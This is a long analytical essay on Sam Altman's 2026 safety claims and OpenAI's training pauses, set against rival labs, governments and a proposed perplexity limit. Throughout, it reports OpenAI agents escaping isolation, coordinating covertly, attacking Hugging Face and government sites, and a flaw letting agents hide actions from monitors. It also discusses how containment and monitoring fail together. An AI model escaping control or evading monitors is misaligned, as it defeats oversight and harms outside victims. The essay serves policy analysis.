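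After the break-in, safety and business interests mostly coincided, so it is harder to tell whether safety prevailed. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a business reason to keep its software from breaking into other companies. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause. He thought the effort was legitimate, but that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure. Toner, who had once voted to dismiss Altman, called the pause a positive sign. To her, pacing means giving laboratories as long as they need to meet a reasonable standard of safety.

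OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic while it waited. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against roughly $40 billion for OpenAI, and Anthropic was expected to go public first.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to get that rating, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. When testers tried to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. In a mock-up of the July test, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs with its production safeguards off, and Astra never did.

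These are good reasons to think Astra was safer than Sol, but weaker reasons to think it was safe enough, because OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and set the passing score while a rival was pulling ahead. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training again later in September after another escape.

### Altman's August interviews

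"Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," Altman told *TIME* in an interview published on 26 August. It is the closest he came before September to the position in Fortune's headline summary. In the same interview he admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. (ThePrint, which quotes the interview, gives OpenAI's valuation in March as $852 billion after it raised $122 billion. Shontell's $730 billion is exactly the difference, so it is probably the value before the new money.)

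Three days earlier, he had explained more fully to the podcaster David Senra how he thinks AI becomes safe. Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026) ("We overestimated how fast AI would change the world") has a Chinese version of the conversation. Altman thinks companies learn safety by releasing models, reporting what goes wrong and correcting it, and that they cannot work it all out in a laboratory beforehand. He cited ChatGPT's billion users as evidence that this works.

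Learning through deployment does work for many problems. A company cannot easily predict how a billion people will use a chatbot, and it can fix most bad answers afterward. But the models that broke into Hugging Face did so in a laboratory test, and one of them was never going to have users, so releasing models sooner would not have revealed the danger. A company with investors would also want to release models anyway, so when OpenAI releases one on this principle, an outsider cannot tell whether it did so for safety or for sales.

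Altman told Senra that he had two great fears. One was that people would lose control of very capable AI, and the other was that, in trying to prevent this, they would let a few companies or individuals control it. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Society and the model will evolve together." TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* interprets him as preferring liberty to safety and opposing government regulation.

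Altman had been in Washington a month before to talk about pacing, which is compatible with this position if governments limit how quickly models become more powerful but not who may use them. His second fear, however, is relevant to the plan he was about to discuss with his staff, because a handful of leading laboratories that agreed among themselves how fast AI should advance would be deciding for everyone else.

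### The staff meeting

On 6 September, three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay warning that the methods for aligning and monitoring models were too weak for laboratories to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He asked for binding standards in place of voluntary promises. Mink, who covered the essay for The Rundown AI newsletter, points out that it gives no numerical trigger for a pause and doesn't say how long one would last.

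The American government was reluctant to support a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Altman had made the same argument about companies in July 2025.

On 11 September, the day of the Fortune interview, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing its most advanced work. He acknowledged to them that some rivals might refuse to join in, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI considering slowing the development of AI* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. The reported remarks leave open what he would do if rivals refused, which is when safety and competition would really conflict.

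OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, because demand for Astra was using up its computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Many of the chips that train a new model can also serve paying customers. With customers waiting, a slower training schedule could have helped sales that autumn by freeing chips, though it would have reduced OpenAI's future lead.

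## What Altman said about safety, investors and speed, and whether the argument holds

Altman did not lay out his case to Shontell step by step. He made it in pieces over an hour, and Fortune then spread the pieces over several articles. Put back together, they come to five premises:

1. A 10% risk of human extinction is unacceptable. This is a paraphrase from the October profile by Shontell, who adds that Altman insisted OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. The nearest thing in his own words comes from Berkowitz and Phifer: "we cannot take actions that would risk losing control of the future to AI".
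2. OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case for its controllability, monitoring and alignment. This is also a paraphrase, from the list of topics that Fortune printed above the transcript. In a remark quoted by Oreskovic, Altman said he did not think OpenAI could "push much further on capabilities without making more progress" on monitoring and alignment.
3. If safety and investors' interests conflict, safety wins. Altman said he would tell investors that OpenAI had to make a decision "extremely against your financial interest right now". Sataua has this quotation, along with his comment that it was "not a hard decision".
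4. OpenAI's corporate structure exists to allow such choices. "We have put up with this incredibly complicated structure for a long time," he said in the interview, and the present moment was "kind of why". The longest version of this quotation is in the IPO story by Ma.
5. A slower OpenAI could still make a lot of money. In Sataua's story, Altman says it could "build an incredibly profitable business".

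The risk of extinction is the reason to slow down, and the safety case determines when to do so. Altman's remarks about investors, structure and profit are his grounds for thinking that OpenAI would slow down. Fortune mostly paraphrases him on extinction risk and the safety case, but quotes his remarks about investors, structure and profit.

### How much risk is too much

Hardly anyone would defend a 10% risk of extinction, but Musk and Amodei, who both run AI companies, have given ranges for the risk that start at 10%. By Altman's standard, they shouldn't be building frontier models unless they think stopping would make things worse.

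Altman avoids this problem by believing that OpenAI's risks are lower. He told Shontell that Astra does not pose an existential risk. But he rejected a 10% risk without naming a figure he would accept. In her first article, Shontell reports him saying that no gamble with humanity is OK. Taken literally, that would put the limit at zero and rule out nearly everything OpenAI does, since nobody can prove that a powerful new model is harmless.

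So the real limit is somewhere between zero and 10%, which is a wide range. The American nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. That is a thousand times lower than 10%, for an accident that would kill far fewer people.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose AI companies release ten models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk from each release is well below 10%, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 9.6%. If five companies release two models each, humanity faces that 9.6% risk even though each chief executive has taken a risk of only about 2%.

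Altman's rule also depends on an estimate of the risk, and people who know the technology well give very different estimates. An executive who puts the risk at 0.1% can follow the rule and continue at full speed, while Hubinger, who puts it at more than 10%, would have to stop.

In Altman's defence, nobody knows how to measure the chance of extinction, and a precise limit might encourage people to produce estimates just below it. His remark that monitoring and alignment need more progress is arguably more useful than a percentage, because OpenAI can test whether its monitors catch a misbehaving model.

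In early October, Altman explained which risks he had in mind. He said the world has to accept some "bad things" that people do with AI but not "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). The bad things include misuse, scams and hacks, and Altman thought the benefits of AI far outweighed them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). Revell presents this as a reply to Anthropic's call for slower development.

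Most people make this kind of trade with cars. But the distinction is hard to maintain in cybersecurity, where a model that makes ordinary hacking easier is also better equipped to break out of a test. Altman told Shontell that the break-ins by OpenAI's agents should not have happened at all. If OpenAI tolerates hacking skill in its models because criminals will do only limited damage with it, the company also has to be confident that its agents will not use it on their own.

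### What a safety case would have to show

Safety cases come from older industries. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then made offshore operators write a safety case, a document showing that they had identified the major hazards and had them under control. A regulator has to accept it before the platform can operate. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, so nobody has to show that a platform is dangerous in order to stop it.

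A safety case for AI would start with a broad claim, such as that a training run will not lead to serious harm, and break it into claims that someone can check. Drawing on Fortune's list of controllability, monitoring and alignment, the company might argue that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, that it could not get out of its closed environment if it tried, and that staff would notice and stop it in time if it got out. Each claim needs evidence, and an honest author would also list the assumptions that could be wrong.

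Several layers of protection can look safer than they are. If each of the three fails one time in ten and the failures are unrelated, all three will fail together once in 1,000 times. But a model capable enough to escape may also be capable enough to avoid detection, in which case the failures tend to happen together. The chance of all three failing could then be as high as one in ten.

Something like this happened in July, when OpenAI's containment, monitoring and alignment all failed together. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, collected the details in a September review. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, were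 not running on those tests. The company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. By its own account, OpenAI had also sometimes rewarded agents during training for getting round obstacles.

This is a good argument for safety cases. Anyone required to write one for the July tests would have had to explain why the monitors were off.

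But how strict a safety case is depends on who judges it. Fortune's editors call the case Altman wants "credible" in one place and "convincing" in another. He did not specify who has to be convinced, how strong the evidence must be or whether anyone outside OpenAI would get to read it.

OpenAI gave a partial answer 17 days later, on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company called for structured safety documents before it continued any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

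*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), by 卜, describes the procedure in more detail. After the training team writes its safety case, a colleague looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent with an independent assessment of the risk. The team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The leader responsible for a run also answers for its safety case in performance reviews.

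These rules are much better than June's, when the staff on call could let a suspicious test continue. A single executive can now stop a run, and OpenAI has given someone the job of disagreeing. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, whereas a British oil company cannot accept its own safety case. The guidelines have triggers for a pause but no maximum level of risk. OpenAI promises to publish its findings after a serious incident, but the safety cases go to auditors and to internal bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, so the public would hear about the cases that failed and have to trust OpenAI about the rest.

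The guidelines are also narrower than the position Fortune attributes to Altman. They cover reinforcement learning, but "train or deploy" would include pretraining and every release. The Preparedness Framework covers releases, but Not For Private Gain points out that the framework describes no safeguards for a model with Critical abilities, because OpenAI intended to update it before any model reached that level. Astra reached that level before the update, and in the campaign's view OpenAI improvised the safeguards when it needed them.

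Four days before the interview, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called Astra's lack of monitorability alarming in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay of the same title. If OpenAI could not monitor Astra well, a strict reading of Altman's own test would have kept it off the market. Altman's remarks to Shontell suggest he would answer that Astra was not among the models he meant. According to Oreskovic, he was talking about OpenAI's most advanced models, still unreleased, when he said that more safety work had to come first. Under that distinction, which OpenAI drew itself, Astra could be released.

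### How hard the decision would be

Altman gave two reasons for putting safety ahead of investors, and they are somewhat at odds. The first is moral: OpenAI would slow down "for the good of humanity", even if that badly hurt its investors. The second is financial: OpenAI could slow down and still become extremely profitable.

If slowing down does OpenAI little harm, the decision is easy for anyone, including an executive who cares only about money. In that case, we can't tell from Altman calling it easy what he would do if OpenAI stood to lose its lead or its funding.

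An invented example shows how much the cost can vary. A company has revenue of $3 billion a month, and a new model would add $500 million a month. Its safety team asks for a two-month delay.

If all its rivals also wait, the company's customers have no better model to switch to, so it loses only two months of the new model's sales, which is $1 billion.

Now suppose one rival releases a comparable model on time. A tenth of the company's existing customers, worth $300 million a month, leave at once. Half of them come back when the delayed model arrives. The other half have signed two-year contracts with the rival and stay away for another 22 months.

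| Lost revenue (invented figures) | All rivals wait | One rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| New model's sales during the delay | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Existing customers who leave during the delay | none | $0.6 billion |
| Customers who stay away for 22 more months | none | $3.3 billion |
| Total | $1.0 billion | $4.9 billion |

The same two months now cost almost five times as much. The loss is greater if the company has to raise money that autumn. The customers who stay away reduce its annual revenue by $1.8 billion. If investors value the company at 18 times its annual revenue, roughly OpenAI's ratio in September, its valuation falls by about $32 billion.

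Delaying a release while a rival ships helps against some dangers more than others. If the company is worried that criminals will misuse its model, waiting achieves little, because they can use the rival's instead. But if it is worried that the model will escape from its own servers, waiting removes that risk whatever the rival does. The usual excuse, that somebody else will go ahead anyway, is therefore weakest for escapes like the break-in at Hugging Face and for losing control of AI, which is one of Altman's two great fears.

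"Not a hard decision" is a fair description of choosing to wait when everyone else waits too. If one rival ships, waiting could lose an executive a funding round, which would make the decision hard.

A more generous reading is that Altman meant the right answer would be obvious, however much it hurt. People often call a decision easy in this sense. He imagined telling investors that the decision went "extremely" against their interests, so he was not thinking only of small losses.

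OpenAI had also made a firmer statement in writing that week. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist called for extreme caution and wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (Pachocki, 2026). Pedro (2026) saved the passage in his public reading notes. The wording covers the hard case, in which rivals carry on scaling, but it leaves OpenAI to decide when holding back is needed. Pachocki went on to say that broader interventions were required.

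Altman's claim about profit is plausible in the short run. OpenAI expected to spend more on computing in 2026 than it was taking in, so it presumably needed investors' money however fast it developed models. Slower training would cut the computing bill and free chips for the customers waiting for Astra. Over several years, the claim depends on whether a rival has a better model to sell, which Altman's sentence doesn't address.

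Three days after the interview, Fortune editor Umoh raised a broader objection in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. She writes that AI's leaders fear a race they are trying to win. She starts from the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. Someone who thinks an institution is going wrong can leave it, as Coxon did, or stay and try to change it. Umoh argues that the people in charge have to decide whether to slow down, and that if they warn of catastrophe, they must eventually change how their own companies behave. She notes that the limits Amodei proposed depended on the whole industry, not on Anthropic acting alone.

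OpenAI gave a good example on 8 September, two days after Pachocki's warning, when it described its progress towards AI that improves itself. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that its AI agents now did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. The speed was partly a choice. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, researchers can influence which abilities they improve, and so far they have mostly favoured self-improvement.

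Fearing a race and running in it is not necessarily hypocritical. The head of an AI lab can sincerely want limits on every lab and still keep racing until they exist, because competitors would go ahead anyway. Umoh's point is that leaders who call for limits should at some stage slow down themselves. OpenAI had done so once, when it paused its most advanced training in August without waiting for Anthropic, which partly answers her point. In September Altman said he was willing to do it again, but he didn't name a finding that would oblige him to.

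### What OpenAI's structure allows

Altman's defence of the "incredibly complicated structure" is the easiest part of his case to check, because the legal documents are public. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it wanted assurance that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not object. Both supervise charities, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Both attorneys general set conditions, which largely match and are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

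The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares. While it holds them, only it can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission or sell itself. The nonprofit can give up the shares, but it must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control.

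Both states also imposed a rule that, on safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

On a safety question, OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' returns at all, unlike the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation. So when Altman told Shontell that choosing safety over investors would be easy, he was partly describing a duty that he and the other directors already had. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats this duty as the most important of 20 concessions that the states won, although the campaign still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

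The difficulty is deciding what counts as a safety issue. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase, as Not For Private Gain noted in its September review. Holding back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon obviously qualifies, but setting a launch date or the size of next year's training budget might be a safety decision or a business one. If OpenAI treats a decision as business, the directors can consider investors' interests again. The people who classify decisions therefore have a lot of power, and in most companies they are the managers.

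The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has the most practical power. It can demand stronger safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board. He is not on the company's board but can attend its meetings as an observer.

A power to halt releases would not have helped in July, however, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the work at Hugging Face. The committee also reviews how OpenAI develops models, and the California memorandum promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. That right may well extend to stopping a training run, but OpenAI has not published the contract between the nonprofit and the company, which would settle the question.

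The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence for what Altman told Shontell about the structure, though Not For Private Gain, which quotes it, could not establish when or why the committee had stepped in.

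It also partly answers an older complaint. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

Weissman's doubt still has some basis, because the two boards have the same members except for Kolter. If the nonprofit's board wanted to overrule the company's board, nearly all of its members would be overruling themselves. The agreements give OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who serves only the nonprofit, and after ten months it had not named one. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

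The nonprofit also owns shares in the company worth close to $200 billion, which will pay for its charitable work. A director could sincerely regard that money as part of the mission, since it could fund a great deal of medical research, and so see a fall in OpenAI's value as a loss to humanity. This weakens the rule against considering stockholders' interests, because the charity is itself a stockholder.

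Altman claimed only that the structure lets OpenAI make decisions against its business interests, and he is right. But the structure does not oblige anyone to make them unless somebody first recognises a safety issue and brings it to the directors. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the warnings that came before the break-in. The directors would also have to keep an unpopular decision in force, which their predecessors failed to do in 2023 even though the law supported them.

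### The delayed IPO

The only concrete thing Altman offered to give up in the interview was an IPO in 2026. He said this was the wrong moment "given everything happening with safety", and that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment and on how the industry and governments could work together. In Berkowitz and Phifer's version of the quotation, he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company".

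The argument is reasonable. A listed company reports its results every quarter, and its employees can watch their savings rise and fall all day. Pausing a training run for a month would be harder to explain to thousands of new shareholders than to a few large investors who knew about OpenAI's mission when they bought in. Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive an IPO, and a delay leaves time to settle that.

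But OpenAI had been leaning towards 2027 before any of this. Ma cites a *New York Times* report of 25 June that the company might put off the sale by a year. A top consideration then was the IPO of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, which had raised $85 billion. Its shares jumped at first, valuing it at $1.8 trillion, then quickly tumbled. Markets were also volatile more generally, and still were in September, when the war with Iran was again pushing up oil prices and inflation forecasts.

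The *Times* report appeared two days before OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged the agents' suspicious activity, and almost four weeks before the company disclosed the break-in. OpenAI would very probably have waited even if it had cared only about money.

That makes the delay weak evidence about Altman's motives. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company interested only in money had an 80% chance of delaying, and one that put safety first had a 95% chance. Someone who thought both descriptions of OpenAI equally likely before the announcement should then raise the probability that it puts safety first from 50% to only 54%.

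It is also unclear how much OpenAI was giving up. Altman told Shontell that "we don't feel pressure" to go public, and the company had raised money as recently as March. OpenAI can train models just as fast while it is private. Waiting even has a drawback for safety, because a public company has to publish audited accounts and a list of the risks it faces, and outsiders could have used both to judge how much commercial pressure OpenAI was under.

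The delay put some pressure on Anthropic. Berkowitz and Phifer thought it was now up to Amodei to respond, since investors had expected both companies to go public in 2026 and he had just called for slower development himself.

Altman may still have meant what he said. OpenAI was leaning towards delaying the sale in June, and in September it ruled it out for 2026. Concern about safety could explain that last step even if the stock market explains why OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay. Postponing the sale in a rising market would have been much stronger evidence of that concern, and so would holding back a finished model while Anthropic sold a better one.

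## What OpenAI and its rivals did afterwards, September to December 2026

OpenAI could postpone its IPO on its own, but much of what Altman wanted depended on other people. He told Shontell that rival laboratories would probably get together on safety, and that the American and Chinese presidents should find it easy to agree on a treaty. "I think that will happen," he said of a meeting with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis. Oreskovic quotes him as adding that the companies "cannot let egos or incentives for profit or anything else get in the way".

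### The one-page treaty

According to Ma, Altman had in mind an agreement between Trump and Xi under which both countries would accept rules on development, testing, monitoring and alignment that developers must meet before going further. The two governments, or an international body, would check that nobody was breaking the rules or racing ahead to gain power over the other side. Altman doubted that a ban on AI that keeps upgrading itself would be enough, but he thought the agreement could fit on one page.

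The rules might fit on a page, but the procedures for checking compliance would probably take more space. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water with a treaty of only five articles. It could be short because each side could detect such explosions from far away. The three countries left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. A training run is more like an underground test, because a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show which model is training inside or whether anyone is monitoring it.

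Commentators disagreed about the idea's chances. The Lowy Institute's *Trump’s Nobel dream could be a global AI safety net*, published on 15 September, was hopeful, partly because the lure of the prize had already influenced Trump's decisions. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an analysis published on ChinaTechNews.com on 20 September, answered Altman's one page with "If only." The US and China had held no official talks on AI since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to resume talks, and American officials wanted at least one round before Xi arrived on 24 September. After several delays, the two sides discussed AI at a preparatory meeting that also covered trade.

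The sceptics were closer to the truth, as the summit between Trump and Xi produced no major breakthrough. The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts thought the summit's working groups could still keep disputes from escalating.

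The channel could still matter a great deal. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick explanation might stop the Chinese government from treating it as an attack. But governments would use the channel after something had gone wrong, and Altman wanted rules that apply beforehand. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Trump said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was well ahead of China. Altman had told Shontell that neither country should risk losing control of AI to beat the other.

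### Slowing down together, and a lawsuit

The laboratories agreed with one another more than the governments did. The day after the interview, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, coordinated first across the American industry and then through an international pact. He also promised independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, similar to that of its employees. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman and other AI executives agreed with him about slowing down.

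Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging", because competitors are generally not allowed to agree to hold back their products. Six days later, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

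The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed on something, and similar statements by several executives in the same week don't prove that. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour plus a bare claim of conspiracy is not enough for such a case to proceed. Altman's comment about "private discussions" is unhelpful to OpenAI because a plaintiff's lawyer would want to know what the executives discussed.

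If there was an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. American engineers once had a rule against competing on price, which they defended by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. A shared testing standard is easier to justify than a ban on price competition, but an agreement only to delay model releases would be closer to the engineers' rule.

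Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. He was right about OpenAI's own work. Antitrust law makes a joint slowdown harder, but it is no reason for OpenAI to continue a dangerous training run, which it can stop without an agreement with a rival.

On 15 September, at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco, Altman had gone further and said that no company should make its safety depend on what rivals do. *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026) covers the conversation. His statement answers the hard case, in which a rival refuses to slow down, better than "not a hard decision" did. It also conflicts with the clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that lets the company relax its safeguards when a less careful rival releases a comparable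 model. If Altman meant what he said, OpenAI should delete the clause.

### The voluntary agreements

In the week of 28 September, Brockman and other AI executives signed an agreement at the White House to establish voluntary standards for the industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Congress had still not passed a law on AI. The standards are not legally binding, though breaking them may embarrass a company and annoy the president.

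Amodei wanted much more. He had proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, that could require tests and audits and block or reverse a release. Altman told *Vanity Fair* that the accord was "much better than nothing" and that more would be needed (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). He thought policymakers had not yet grasped how quickly AI was improving.

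That assessment was fair, because a president who had ruled out brakes a few days earlier was unlikely to sign anything that forced a company to stop. OpenAI restarted its paused training the same week and said it did so because it had fixed its security, so there is no sign that the agreement affected the date.

In August, OpenAI had backed a stronger measure at home, a California law that requires AI companies to publish a safety framework and a plan for catastrophic risks, and to report any loss of control over a model. It also asked the state to add monitoring during development. The law also applies to all of OpenAI's large rivals in the state, so OpenAI would not bear the compliance costs alone.

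On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

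### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November, eleven weeks after the interview, Altman and Brockman made the most specific proposal, that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

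As a yardstick they offered an idea of Pachocki's, a model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text. Testers take a passage the model has not seen and record the probability it gives to each word that actually comes next. For a passage of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. In practice models predict fragments of words, but the arithmetic is the same. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity that no model may go below.

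The measure has advantages for a treaty or pact because it takes little computation and falls fairly predictably as a laboratory uses more computing power. A company could therefore often tell before a training run whether the finished model would cross the threshold.

Next-token prediction is a strange way to compare AI with people, though. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did worse than even quite small models of the time, so by this measure AI passed human ability years ago. Somebody would also still have to decide which score counts as dangerously far ahead.

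Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which its cofounder Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. Kaplan knows the measure well, having been lead author of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which described how prediction improves with model size, data and computing power. But he thought the measure missed much of what makes models capable and was easy to game. He also expected it to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

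That last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its model that way. A badly chosen limit could therefore encourage more of the kind of training that had helped cause the break-in at Hugging Face.

The proposal goes beyond what Altman told Shontell because it would tie safeguards to a number, but it would bind OpenAI only once its rivals agreed on that number. Under the principle Altman had stated at Dreamforce, OpenAI could adopt a limit for itself first and invite the others to follow.

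On the same day, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic, acting alone, had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. That makes it a clearer example of putting safety before speed than either of OpenAI's pauses, both of which followed an escape. But the delay may not achieve much. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic was continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime.

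### The second pause

On Sunday 20 September, nine days after the interview, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the network restrictions around a test and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since it tightened security in August. The company disclosed the escape on Friday 25 September and said it was pausing the training of its most advanced models.

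Condon dates the decision to that Friday, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving government websites. But Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, wrote that all inference for the most capable models "remains stopped", which suggests that the halt had started earlier. Inference means running a trained model, so OpenAI had stopped using these models as well as training them. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore lasted between six and eleven days.

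In this case, safety concerns clearly changed the timing. The breach was small. An agent had asked a chatbot some questions, and there is no known victim. OpenAI's threshold for stopping had already fallen in August and was now even lower.

But OpenAI also had business reasons to stop that week. It had already acknowledged dozens of incidents in which its agents acted without permission on the internet, some of them affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. The research firm Transluce had found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and lawmakers were pressing for a slowdown.

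The pause probably had a modest financial cost. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 was about $137 million a day. If a tenth of that capacity had stood idle, which is only a guess, the pause would have wasted between $80 million and $150 million. The true figure could be lower, because OpenAI may have used some of the chips to serve customers who were waiting for Astra. The lost time is harder to value in dollars, but losing a week or so is much less serious than losing most of August.

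OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. It also barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. One flaw, in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software, could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have now released one, which makes many people outside OpenAI a little safer.

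OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again. This fits what Altman told Shontell. The company was slower to announce the restart, disclosing it on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Any safety case that relied on monitoring would have been wrong while that vulnerability existed. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Reuters adds that by then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

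### Outside assessors

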